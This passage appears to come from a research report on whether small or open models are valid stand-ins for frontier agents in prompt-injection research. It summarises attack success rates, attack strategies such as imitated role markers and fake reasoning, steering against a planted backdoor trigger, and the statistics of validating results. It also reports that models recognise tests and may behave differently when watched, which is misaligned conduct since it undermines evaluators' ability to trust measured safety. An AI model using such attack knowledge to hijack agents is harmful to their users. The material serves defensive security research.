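The improved safeguards, which include a new system prompt and a classifier that detects injections, reduced the rate by 80–86% for every model. Sonnet 4 with them was four times as hard to attack as Opus 4.5 without them. A researcher who uses a bare open model as a stand-in for a commercial browser agent omits the part of the product that mattered most in this test. Researchers also need to know which safeguards were on, because the older ones barely helped Opus 4.5.

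Attacks succeed less often against more recent models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample, the same attacker would probably succeed in at most about 2.3% of similar ones. On a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injection, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 system card that Opus 5's largest safety gains for agents were in resisting injection during coding, computer use and browsing. Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, its most robust model so far on the external benchmark.

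Progress hasn't been steady, though. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, attacks from the ART benchmark succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview 0.1% of the time on one attempt and almost never within a hundred. But *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes the later Mythos 5, with its safeguards, as less effective at blocking injections. Simula criticises Anthropic for reporting this with little emphasis under a reassuring headline, and notes that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 show similar declines.

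Researchers can rarely check a stand-in against figures this detailed. VentureBeat compared system cards from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic published injection results for four settings. OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks delivered through connected services. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.x, and Meta published AgentDojo results for its open models.

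### Judges that make different mistakes on different models

Many tests use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and the judge's errors can depend heavily on which model was attacked. Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as a judge while searching for attacks and compared its verdicts with AgentDojo's fixed checks. The judge recognised every successful attack but also labelled many failures as successes. Of the successes it reported, 52.3% were real for Qwen3 4B and 29.4% for GPT-5.

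These figures seem to show that the judge was worse on GPT-5, but the opposite is true. Precision depends on how many attacks succeed as well as on how good the judge is. If s is the true success rate and f is the share of failed attacks that the judge calls successful, a judge that misses no successes has

precision = s / [s + f(1 − s)]

Hofer and colleagues also give the judge's overall accuracy, and the two measures together determine s and f.

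| | Qwen3 4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 52.3% | 29.4% |
| Accuracy | 53.1% | 85.9% |
| Attacks that really succeeded (s) | 51% | 6% |
| Attacks the judge called successful | 98% | 20% |
| Failed attacks the judge called successful (f) | 97% | 15% |

On Qwen3 4B, the judge labeled nearly every attack a success. It scored whether the agent's first response suggested it would follow the attacker's instructions, and Qwen's often did, but Qwen then failed to carry out the attack. On GPT-5, the judge correctly identified 85% of failures. Its precision was low only because successes were so rare that a modest number of false alarms outnumbered them.

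Hofer and colleagues based their published success rates on the fixed checks, so the judge's errors didn't distort them directly. A study that relied on the judge alone would have reported 98% for the small model and 20% for GPT-5, instead of 51% and 6%. Correcting both results by the judge's error rate on the small model would not solve the problem, because it would give GPT-5 a success rate below zero. Researchers have to check a judge separately on each model, either by hand or against fixed rules.

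### Hosting, compression and templates

Researchers usually run open models on their own machines and reach closed ones through a vendor's service. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's parameters and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It warns that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results, especially for security, because a service can add filters or instructions that the downloaded model lacks.

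CAISI ran the model at 8-bit precision because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users. To check that compression and setup hadn't harmed the model, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. Those scores don't show whether the model's resistance to injection changed. In Evertz and colleagues' tests, compression changed how often Llama 3.1 8B revealed its secret key, so a compressed model might keep its science and mathematics scores and still respond differently to attacks.

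Small details of the prompt can also affect results. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a short format instruction that Z.ai supplies. Hofer and colleagues omitted Gemma 3 4B from their search-based attacks because they could not find a working chat template that let it call tools. Other researchers might write their own template, but the score would then partly measure how well that template matched the format the model learned in training. Commercial vendors handle this formatting themselves, so the problem mostly affects the open stand-in.

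### Do benchmarks rank models in the same order?

Li and colleagues compared how four benchmarks ranked their 12 models and found no agreement. But only AgentDojo and InjecAgent test injection. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out a user's harmful requests, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules under pressure to meet a target. An agent could do well on one of these and badly on another without either benchmark being wrong. Because ten models tied at zero on InjecAgent, the study provides very little evidence on whether injection benchmarks agree.

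Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match. For m benchmarks, W is related to the average correlation between pairs of rankings by

average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

With four benchmarks, unrelated rankings give a Kendall's W of 0.25 on average. The published value, 0.10 (p = 0.94), corresponds to an average correlation of −0.2 between pairs of rankings, so the benchmarks disagreed slightly more than chance would predict.

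Li and colleagues report that AgentDojo attacks succeeded 100% of the time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 40% of the time on Grok 4.20, which was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench. In *Meta-SecAlign*, AgentDojo attacks rarely succeeded on GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Even an agent that always obeyed the attacker would struggle to reach 100%, because some of the attacker's goals are hard to carry out.

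The AgentDojo attack success rates may be reversed. Li and colleagues calculated them as one minus a "security" score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the result is the share of attacks that failed. The models rank in similar orders in four of the AgentDojo environments, which Li and colleagues cite as evidence that the 100% rates reflect real vulnerability. The orders would be just as similar if the scores were reversed in every environment.

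Reversing the AgentDojo scores would change the conclusion. For the 11 models with results on all four benchmarks, the published table gives a W of 0.19 after correcting for ties, slightly above the published 0.10 but still no sign of agreement. With the AgentDojo scores reversed, W is 0.56, which would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.01). About half of that agreement comes from Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe of the 11 on every benchmark. Until someone checks how the scores were calculated, the study is poor evidence that benchmarks contradict each other.

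The results in *Meta-SecAlign* are better evidence that injection benchmarks can disagree, since GPT-5 did worse than the hardened Llama 3.3 70B on SEP but better on AgentDojo.

Agreement between benchmarks wouldn't show that they predict what happens in real use. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 benchmarks, of which 34 run in simulated sandboxes and only one runs on live systems. They found none that had been checked against records of real incidents.

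### Do frontier models recognise the tests?

A frontier model may recognise that a simulated office with invented colleagues is a test. It might then look for injections and resist one that it would follow in real use, or it might be more likely to follow one because nothing real is at stake. Small models may respond to the same cues differently or miss them, which would make the comparison between a stand-in and its target less fair.

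The available evidence comes from audits of Claude's general behaviour, not from injection tests. In about 1,800 audits, Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test less than 10% of the time, mostly in unusual or unrealistic situations. Anthropic examined the model's internal states and concluded that the model's suspicion of being tested wasn't hiding much bad behaviour.

Anthropic used internal evidence to judge whether Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that 43% of audits met this standard, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with the one for Opus 4.5, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. As cheema points out, they also don't show whether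 recognising a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Even if a model recognised 43% of injection tests as tests and resisted every attack in them, a true attack success rate of 5% would still appear as about 2.9%, provided the recognised tests were otherwise as easy to attack as the rest. That is a smaller distortion than leaving out the improved browser safeguards or counting one attempt instead of a hundred. But the recognition rate in injection tests could be far above 43%, especially in benchmarks that have been public for years.

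Size doesn't seem to determine how often a model recognises tests. Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model of its generation, reasoned about being tested more often than any other Claude model up to the release of Opus 4.5. Anthropic traced the difference between Haiku and Opus to parts of its training that had accidentally encouraged such reasoning, which it removed before training Opus. A small open model trained differently could therefore recognise tests more or less often than its target, and researchers can't predict which from its size alone.

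## Which open model makes the best stand-in?

The most promising stand-in for a frontier agent would be a small model that the agent's developer had distilled from it, or trained to imitate it, but researchers can rarely get one. They usually have to choose among a small model from another developer, a small open model from the same developer, and a very large open model. Nobody has shown that any of these resists prompt injection the way a frontier agent does, so the best choice depends on which differences matter least for the researcher's question.

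| Stand-in | Shares with the target | Cost | Access | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, from another developer | General design, some public training text | One graphics card | Full parameters | Size, training recipe, role markers |
| Small, from the target's developer | Possibly data, methods and role markers | One graphics card | Full parameters | Size, later training |
| Very large open model | Skill at long tasks | Several data-centre cards, or a fee per token | Full parameters if self-hosted | Training recipe, often resistance to injection |
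| Small, distilled from the target | The target's way of answering, and its data if the developer helps | From thousands to millions of dollars to make, then one graphics card | Full parameters | Size, possibly resistance to injection |

### A small model from another developer

A small open model is the cheapest and most common choice, but its attack success rates can be far from those of the frontier agent it stands in for. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections on five models that were producing compliance documents. The injections succeeded 89.7% of the time on Qwen 2.5 7B, 85.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and 83.8% on Mistral 7B, compared with 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5.

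The three small models come from three companies, and their rates differ by less than six points, but Sonnet 5's rate is about an eighth of theirs. A researcher who tested only the small models might wrongly conclude that the result was general. Testing more small models doesn't help if they are all missing the same training.

The small models are also little help in identifying the most dangerous attacks, because most kinds of attack worked on them more than 83% of the time. Sonnet 5 followed at most 5% of the injections in four categories, including those that tried to override its instructions or extract data. Its average was 10.7%, so at least one other category must have had a much higher success rate than that.

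The gap is smaller for some targets, such as GPT-4o. Refusal rates can also be similarly low. In *INFUSE*, no small open model or commercial model refused in more than 1% of runs.

### A small open model from the target's developer

A small open model from the target's developer costs no more to run than one from another company, and it may share some of the target's data, methods and role markers. The role markers are the best-documented advantage. When Chang and colleagues attacked GPT-4o and Grok-3 with imitated role markers, those copied from an open model by the target's developer worked best.

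The later training can still be very different. In Ye and colleagues' file-leaking tests, ordinary injections worked far more often on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b than on GPT-5. Models from the same developer can also differ between generations. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, so an open model that resembled Gemini 2.5 Pro could be a poor guide to Gemini 3 Pro.

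Models from one developer don't always resemble each other internally, either. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) compared the lists of numbers that models use to represent each token. Different sizes of GPT-2 arranged the tokens in similar ways, and so did different sizes of Llama 3, at least in the numbers used to produce output. Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, did not. Lee and colleagues couldn't explain this without knowing more about how Google trained the models.

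### A very large open model

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 501.3 billion parameters. Beam uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token, which saves computation, but the hardware still has to hold them all in memory. At one byte per parameter, they take up about 500 gigabytes and require at least seven 80-gigabyte cards, not counting working memory, while Llama 3.1 8B's parameters would take up 8 gigabytes.

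Changing such a model is harder than running it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and that repeating their training requires the data and code, not just the parameters. With only the parameters, a researcher therefore can't retrain the model without one part of the training to see whether that part made it resistant.

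Researchers who pay a hosting service avoid the cost of hardware but lose access to the model's parameters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that a test using 100 million tokens would cost $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

These prices come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It also gives the main reason to choose a very large open model, which is that the best ones can do much of what a frontier agent could do a few months earlier. AISI estimates the lag in cyber capability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

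How far open models lag behind frontier models depends on the test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse than the less capable Sonnet 4.5 on the network attack. AISI warns that its results don't support conclusions about other capabilities.

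### Why similar capability doesn't mean similar resistance

An ordinary capability test gives a model one set of instructions and scores how well it carries them out. A model that obeyed every instruction it read, whatever the source, would lose no points. A developer can therefore match frontier models on these tests without training its model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources.

GLM-5.2, for example, came close to recent Claude models in AISI's tests, but CAISI's tailored attacks needed fewer rounds to hijack it than to hijack closed US models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, from Google DeepMind, reports that three newer models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, showed "remarkably low resistance" to injection despite high scores on capability benchmarks.

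Google DeepMind's researchers used 100 invented scenarios in which the injected action was harmless but unrelated to the user's task. In one, the attack tried to make an agent arranging a tutoring session record someone's vital signs. They chose harmless actions because a model might refuse a dangerous one for being dangerous, even if it couldn't tell who had given the instruction. The open models might therefore do better against injections with obviously harmful goals. The only closed models in the comparison are Google's, tested without their external protections, so the results don't show how far the open models are from Claude or GPT.

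Large open models may also have different weaknesses from the models they stand in for. In the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues found that fake reasoning was among the three most effective strategies against OpenAI's models, Claude and the open models. But the open models were also especially susceptible to strategies that didn't rank near the top overall. A researcher who used an open model to decide which attacks to defend against could therefore choose the wrong ones.

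A very large open model is useful when a small one lacks the skill for the task, such as testing whether a permission system lets an agent finish a long job. It is less useful for estimating how often prompt injections will succeed against a particular commercial agent.

### Distilling a stand-in from the target

Evidence from jailbreaks suggests that a stand-in's internal resemblance to its target matters. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. To measure resemblance, they gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which 100 others it represented as closest to each one. If G and G′ are the resulting sets of neighbouring pairs for two models, then

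similarity = (number of pairs in both G and G′) / (number of pairs in either)

When two models were very similar, a prompt's strength on one always predicted fairly well whether it would work on the other. For less similar models, it did so only in some cases. These results are about how prompts rank, so the models' overall success rates could still be very different.

Angell and colleagues also found that distilling a target into a small model from another family made the two more similar and improved transfer, but distilling within a family hardly changed the models' similarity. The researchers expected little change within a family, because developers often distil a family's smaller models from a larger one or train them on the same data. A small model from the target's own family may therefore already have most of the resemblance that distillation could give it.

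The study involved no agents, injections or closed targets. Vendors also usually don't show outsiders a model's full reasoning, so a small model that an outsider distilled from a commercial agent could learn to imitate the agent's answers without learning how it decides which instructions to follow.

### The proposal for "analog" models

Developers could make much better distilled models than outsiders can. In *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) argue that the law should require developers to release a small open model, called an analog, for each frontier model. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters as the frontier model. The developer would train it with the same data and objectives, using the same or a closely related architecture, and then distil the frontier model into it. An analog with 8 billion parameters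 could represent a model with 160 billion to 1.6 trillion.

The developer would release the analog one to three months after the frontier model, under a licence that lets anyone study it. It would also publish a general description of the data and enough documentation to repeat the distillation. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest making this voluntary for the first year, then enforcing it through existing laws such as US export controls and the EU's AI Act.

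They estimate the cost of an 8-billion-parameter analog at Amazon's list prices.

| Step | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 5,700 | $70,053 |
| Distillation | 1,000 | $12,290 |
| Safety training | 700 | $8,603 |
| Hosting for three years | – | $1,813 |
| Total | 7,400 | $92,759 |

They estimate that this is about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. But 5,700 GPU-hours is far too little to train an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on as much data as a frontier model. If each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a realistic rate for an Nvidia H100, 5,700 GPU-hours is enough to train the smaller model on about 170 billion tokens. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take about 800,000 GPU-hours and cost nearly $10 million at the same prices.

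A developer could reduce the bill by using a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token, or by paying less than list price. Even the full price would probably be manageable, since Beam's reinforcement learning alone used 10,500 newer processors for four weeks, or about seven million GPU-hours. The 700 GPU-hours of safety training are a more serious concern for injection research, because such a short course might not reproduce the target's resistance if that came from long training against changing attacks. Distillation might pass on some of that resistance, but only if the examples included injections.

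### What the steering experiments show

The proposal depends on the claim that safety methods developed on small models also work on large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues cite work on scaling laws, compression and small models that supervise larger ones, but their most direct evidence comes from two experiments with steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal state to make a behaviour more or less likely.

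In one of the experiments, Lee and colleagues found vectors on Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and used them on the 8-billion-parameter version. The models' internal states have different lengths, so each vector had to be translated first. At the chosen layer, the larger model's state became

h′ = h + F(h) + αAv

where h is the state before the layer, F(h) is the layer's usual update, v is the small model's vector and α sets its strength. The matrix A does the translation. Lee and colleagues fitted it by matching how the two models represent the same 100,000 tokens. On two-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal, the translated vectors mostly had effects similar to those of vectors found on the larger model itself.

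The other experiment, by Oozeer and colleagues, used a planted behaviour that a trigger set off. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, a vector translated from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model cut the trigger's success rate from about 100% to under 5% on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen and a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Oozeer also co-wrote the proposal.

In these examples, an intervention did carry over between models, but the conditions were very different from an attack on a frontier agent. The largest model steered had 8 billion parameters. The planted behaviour was fixed and known to the researchers, whereas an attacker can keep changing an injection until it works. When Yu and colleagues edited the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B during adaptive injection attacks, a fixed direction didn't help even on the model they had calculated it for.

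Upadhyay and colleagues also make the evidence sound more uniform than it is. They describe token representations as having almost the same shape in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, without mentioning that Gemma 2 is an exception. In the larger Llama 3 models, the similarity appeared in the representations used to produce output but not in those used to read input.

A close match in token representations may reveal little about security. Lee and colleagues found a correlation close to 1 between the token representations of each Llama 3 model and those of its instruction-tuned version, even though instruction tuning greatly changes how a model responds to commands. Two models could therefore match almost perfectly on this measure and still differ in whether they obey an injection.

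Applying a translated vector also requires access to the larger model's internal states, so outside researchers could develop a method on an analog, but only the developer could try it on the closed model. Releasing analogs would therefore help safety most if developers also agreed to test outsiders' methods and publish the results.

### Objections to analog models

Upadhyay and colleagues answer several objections to the rule. They argue that the size limit, the delay and careful editing of the documentation would protect trade secrets. They expect little lost revenue, because an analog would be too weak to compete with the full product. They also argue that standard reports would limit the regulatory burden, and that doubling the cost to allow for staff would still bring it to only 0.2% of a frontier training budget. In response to the concern that the rule could draw attention away from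 other safety policies, they present it as an addition to them.

Their answer on misuse is less convincing. They propose a security evaluation before release, limits on the analog's abilities, and guidelines for filtering its output. But AISI points out that developers can't impose filters or monitoring on everyone who runs a downloaded model, and that users can often remove its trained refusals.

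Upadhyay and colleagues want the evaluation to ensure that an analog doesn't help people develop jailbreaks, but an analog that responds to attacks just as its target does would be ideal for practising them. If similarity improves transfer for injections, as it seems to for jailbreaks, the analogs most useful to defenders would also be the most useful to attackers. The delay gives a developer up to three months to find and fix weaknesses first, but it doesn't remove this conflict.

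Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviours may appear only in frontier models and that research on transfer is at an early stage, so they call for continued testing and regular reviews of the policy. They also point to Meta's Llama models, which researchers have used in more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies. That shows demand for open models, but not how often the findings hold for closed ones.

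### What small models can predict about training

Research on training data provides better evidence that small models can predict the behaviour of larger ones. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether the data that helped a small model would also help a large one. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, they trained language models of several sizes on each of ten datasets and compared their performance on six tests.

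Small models usually tracked how the choice of dataset affected a 760-million-parameter model. Models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less computing power, tracked it closely. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters and 370 times less computing power, still tracked it well on four tests but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests.

Some small models were useful predictors even when their own answers were no better than guesses. This is possible because Khaddaj and colleagues compared loss, which depends on the probability a model gives to the correct answer. Suppose better data raises that probability from 20% to 24% on a question with four choices. The model may still rank another answer first and get the question wrong, but its loss falls from 1.61 to 1.43. The same data might raise a larger model's probability from 40% to 60% and change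 its answer.

A developer could use the same approach to choose training data that helps its model resist prompt injection. It could train small versions of the model on different datasets and measure the probability that each version gives to the attacker's tool call. Even if the small models lacked the skill to complete many attacks, these probabilities might show which data was worth using on the full model. Nobody has shown that the prediction works for injection, but it might, because the developer would make the same change to the data for both models and keep most of the training recipe fixed.

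How small those versions could be depends on the task. When Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to pick training data for the 760-million-parameter model, the benefit began to shrink once training the small model took only about a quarter of the computing power used to train the larger one. That margin is much narrower than the factor of 175 in the comparison of losses.

The study offers much less support for testing an attack on a finished Llama model and applying the result to Claude, because no matched series of training runs connects the two. Losses that rise and fall together also don't show whether two models have the same attack success rate. The tests measured average performance on fixed questions, while an attacker looks for the input on which a model does worst.

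## How can a stand-in be tested before its results are relied on?

A researcher can test a stand-in by using its results to predict how the target will behave, then running a small sample of the same cases on the target. No number of small-model experiments can replace that sample. The sample size needed depends on the claim. A few hundred trials may be enough to show that a defence works on the target, but far too few to show that it works equally well on both models. Very few studies in agent security have tested their stand-ins this way.

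### Writing down the prediction

The researcher first decides which kind of claim to carry over from the stand-in to the frontier agent. Suppose a defence cuts attack success on a small open model from 30% to 15%. The researcher might predict that the frontier agent's rate will also be 15% with the defence, that it will fall by 15 points, or that it will halve. If the rate then falls from 4% to 2%, the first two predictions are wrong and the third is right. A researcher who chose among them after seeing the result could claim success in almost any case.

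The researcher next runs the full experiment on the stand-in, including a check that it can carry out the attacker's tasks at all. Then, before running anything on the target, the researcher records the predicted figure, the range that would count as agreement, and the target's exact version.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, shows why the details of a prediction matter. Before adding more models, its authors predicted that the correlation between capability and safety would lie between −0.20 and +0.25, with a confidence interval that excluded −0.44. The estimate fell in that range, but the interval included −0.44, so they reported that only half of the prediction had held.

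Researchers can make predictions about models that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tested 14 models, then in March 2026 registered a fixed protocol and rules for which future models would count. The first eligible release was the main test, and five later ones were used to check whether the result lasted. A security researcher could do the same for a vendor's next agent, which would make it impossible to adjust the prediction to fit the results.

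### Matching the sample

The target has to face the same tasks, tools and scoring as the stand-in, because small differences in setup can look like differences between models. In tests by Evertz and colleagues, a 4-bit version of CodeLlama 7B from one source revealed its secret key in 15% of attempts, while a 4-bit version from another source did so in 58%. Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, released under the same product name, revealed theirs in 4.6% and 16.1% of attempts. The format of the data matters too. Across all the models that Khodayari and colleagues tested, 3.9% of injections worked when the page was plain text and 0.2% when it was a raw server response.

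The researcher should draw the sample at random from all the cases, including those where the attack failed on the stand-in. A sample of only successful attacks can show how many carry over to the target, but it would miss any that work only there. If the claim is about how vulnerable the target is, the researcher also has to develop some attacks directly against it.

### Why more small-model runs aren't enough

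The defence could halve attack success on the frontier agent or do nothing there, and the small model would behave identically in either case. Even a million runs on the small model therefore couldn't show which is true.

The same point holds for the size of the error. If τ′ is the defence's true effect on the stand-in, τ its effect on the target, and σ²/n the sampling variance after n runs, the expected squared error from using the stand-in's estimate for the target is

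(τ′ − τ)² + σ²/n

More runs on the small model reduce sampling error, but not the error caused by differences between that model and the target. If a defence lowers attack success by 15 points on the small model and by one point on the target, more runs will narrow the confidence interval around an estimate that is 14 points too high.

A researcher can test several small models to see how much the effect varies among them, then fit a trend to the results. But the trend may change before it reaches the target model's size. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) found that smaller models gave noisier results and occasionally pointed in the wrong direction. Repeating the tests can average out the noise, but only testing a larger model can show which direction is right for larger models. This is why König and colleagues insist on some experiments at a larger scale.

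### How many trials the sample needs

To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, a researcher needs roughly this many trials in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. In each row of the table, the defence halves the attack success rate.

| Without defence | With defence | Trials per group |
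|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | about 120 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 4% | 2% | about 1,140 |
| 1.0% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |

Much of the appeal of small models is that attacks on them succeed often, so a researcher can detect a halving of the success rate with about a fortieth of the trials that a robust frontier agent would require, and each trial is cheaper. But the saving disappears if the defence has a different effect on the frontier agent. If it halves the success rate on the small model but does nothing for the frontier agent, the researcher still needs some 9,400 trials on the frontier agent to find that out.

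If none of 600 attacks succeeds, the true success rate is probably below about 0.5%, but it may not be zero. A rate of 0.5% would produce no successes in 600 trials about one time in 20. If no attacks succeed either with or without the defence, the sample gives almost no evidence about whether the defence helps.

The formula also assumes independent trials, and AgentDojo has only 629 cases. To reach 4,700 trials, a researcher would have to run each case about eight times, and repeats of one case tend to turn out alike. If the correlation between repeats is ρ, then m repeats are worth

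m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent trials. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, estimated a correlation of 0.21 for whether agents damaged a company's database. If injections behave similarly, eight repeats are worth about three independent trials, and 5,032 runs of AgentDojo are worth about 2,000.

A researcher can make the sample smaller in two ways. The first is to run the same cases with and without the defence and compare them in pairs. If the defence stops the attack in 18% of cases and causes a new failure in 3%, this takes about 70 cases, each run twice, rather than 120 separate cases per group. The second is to use stronger attacks, which succeed more often before the defence is added. For example, the attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues trained broke GPT-5.6 Luna in most AgentDojo cases when given ten attempts at each. At rates like that, a modest sample is enough even for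 a frontier agent.

### Levels

To support a claim about how often attacks succeed, the researcher checks calibration: attacks with a predicted success rate of 20% should succeed about 20% of the time. Each type of attack needs its own check because errors can cancel out in the overall average. Suppose the stand-in's results predict that 40% of injections in emails will succeed and none on web pages, but on the target none succeed in emails and 40% succeed on web pages. With equal numbers of each, both averages are 20%, though the prediction was wrong for both types. Estimating a rate near 20% to within five points takes about 250 trials, so checking emails and web pages separately would take about 500.

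Large errors take far fewer trials to find. Based on the figures in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, a researcher who used Llama 3.1 8B's success rate of about 85% to predict Claude Sonnet 5's would expect 17 successes in 20 trials but typically see about two. Anyone with access to the target model can run a test of that size.

### Rankings

The usual measure for a claim about ranking is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match and −1 when one reverses the other. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared five training settings on Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The correlation between the two models' rankings was 0.90, which the paper describes as good consistency.

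But five items can appear in only 120 different orders, and ten of those would give a correlation at least that strong in one direction or the other. The probability of such a result by chance is about 8%, which is not significant at the 5% level. The same would be true of five attacks, defences or models. With five items, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal is significant. With six, the correlation has to reach 0.89, and with ten, 0.65. The correlation of about 0.5 between the rankings of ten defences on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B is therefore too weak to rule out that the two orders are unrelated.

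Even a statistically significant correlation may not show close agreement. A correlation of 0.65 across ten items is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from almost zero to about 0.9.

Disagreements about the order of practically tied items don't matter, so *Predictable Scaling* (2026) leaves out differences too small to tell from noise before calculating the rank correlation. It also points out that a prediction can get the order right but distort the size of the differences, so a good rank correlation doesn't show how much a defence helps.

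The stand-in's settings can also change the result. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), the correlation between small and large models' rankings of training datasets was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates. Much lower learning rates improved the agreement. If a researcher tunes a stand-in until it matches the target, the final check needs new cases, because the old ones influenced the choice of settings.

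### Effects of defences

To test a stand-in for a claim about a defence, the researcher compares the defence's effect on the target with its effect on the stand-in. Showing that the defence works on the target takes far fewer trials than showing that it works equally well on both. Suppose the defence lowers the stand-in's attack success rate by 20 points, as established by a very large number of runs, and lowers the target's from 30% to 15%. About 120 trials per group would probably be enough to detect the target's 15-point fall, but detecting that this fall is five points smaller than the stand-in's would take about 1,060 per group. Finding no significant difference between the two effects with only 120 trials per group is therefore not evidence that they are equal.

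Errors by a language model that judges the attacks can make a helpful defence look harmful. Suppose a defence lowers the true success rate from 20% to 15%, but also makes the agent quote the injection when it refuses, which leads the judge to label some refusals as successful attacks. If the judge labels every successful attack correctly but mislabels 5% of failed attacks without the defence and 15% with it, the measured success rate rises from 24% to about 28%. The researcher therefore has to check the judge's accuracy separately with and without the defence.

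One successful comparison also can't show that a stand-in predicts the effects of defences in general. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, studied a similar problem at companies that test changes to AI products offline before trying them on users. Even if an offline score agrees with human judgement on individual answers, it may not predict which changes will help users. To find out, a company needs to have measured the effects of many past changes both offline and on users. In injection research, each defence would provide one pair of measurements: its effect on the stand-in and its effect on the target.

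Noise makes the relationship between these pairs look weaker than it is. In one of Schultzberg's invented examples, the true offline effects account for 60% of the variation in the true effects on users, but measurement error makes it look like 24%. A researcher should correct for this before rejecting a stand-in. But the correction doesn't help when the true relationship is weak. In 183 real experiments from the website Upworthy, the offline scores were precise but predicted so little that Schultzberg's decision rule would have sent every change to a live test.

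### Shared weaknesses

To test whether two models have the same weaknesses, the researcher compares their results case by case. Simple agreement can be misleading, as in the counts that Korgul and colleagues published for two models used as web agents, neither of them small.

| | Worked on GPT-5 | Failed on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked on DeepSeek-R1 | 71 | 202 |
| Failed on DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 348 |

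DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 had the same result in 419 of the 630 cases (67%). But guessing that GPT-5 would resist every attack would have been right in 550 cases (87%), without running a stand-in. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is low at 0.26, but it could not have exceeded 0.32 because attacks succeeded so much more often on DeepSeek-R1 than on GPT-5.

It is more useful to report the share of the target's weaknesses that the stand-in found, 89% here, and how often the target failed where the stand-in had resisted. To estimate that share to within ten points, a researcher needs about 38 successful attacks on the target. That takes about 300 random cases if attacks succeed as often as they did against GPT-5 here, but 3,800 if they succeed 1% of the time.

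Chance also makes two models look less alike than they are, because the same attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, dealt with this by collecting 20 responses to each prompt. They then divided the correlation r between two models' success rates by a measure of how consistent each model was with itself:

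corrected r = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

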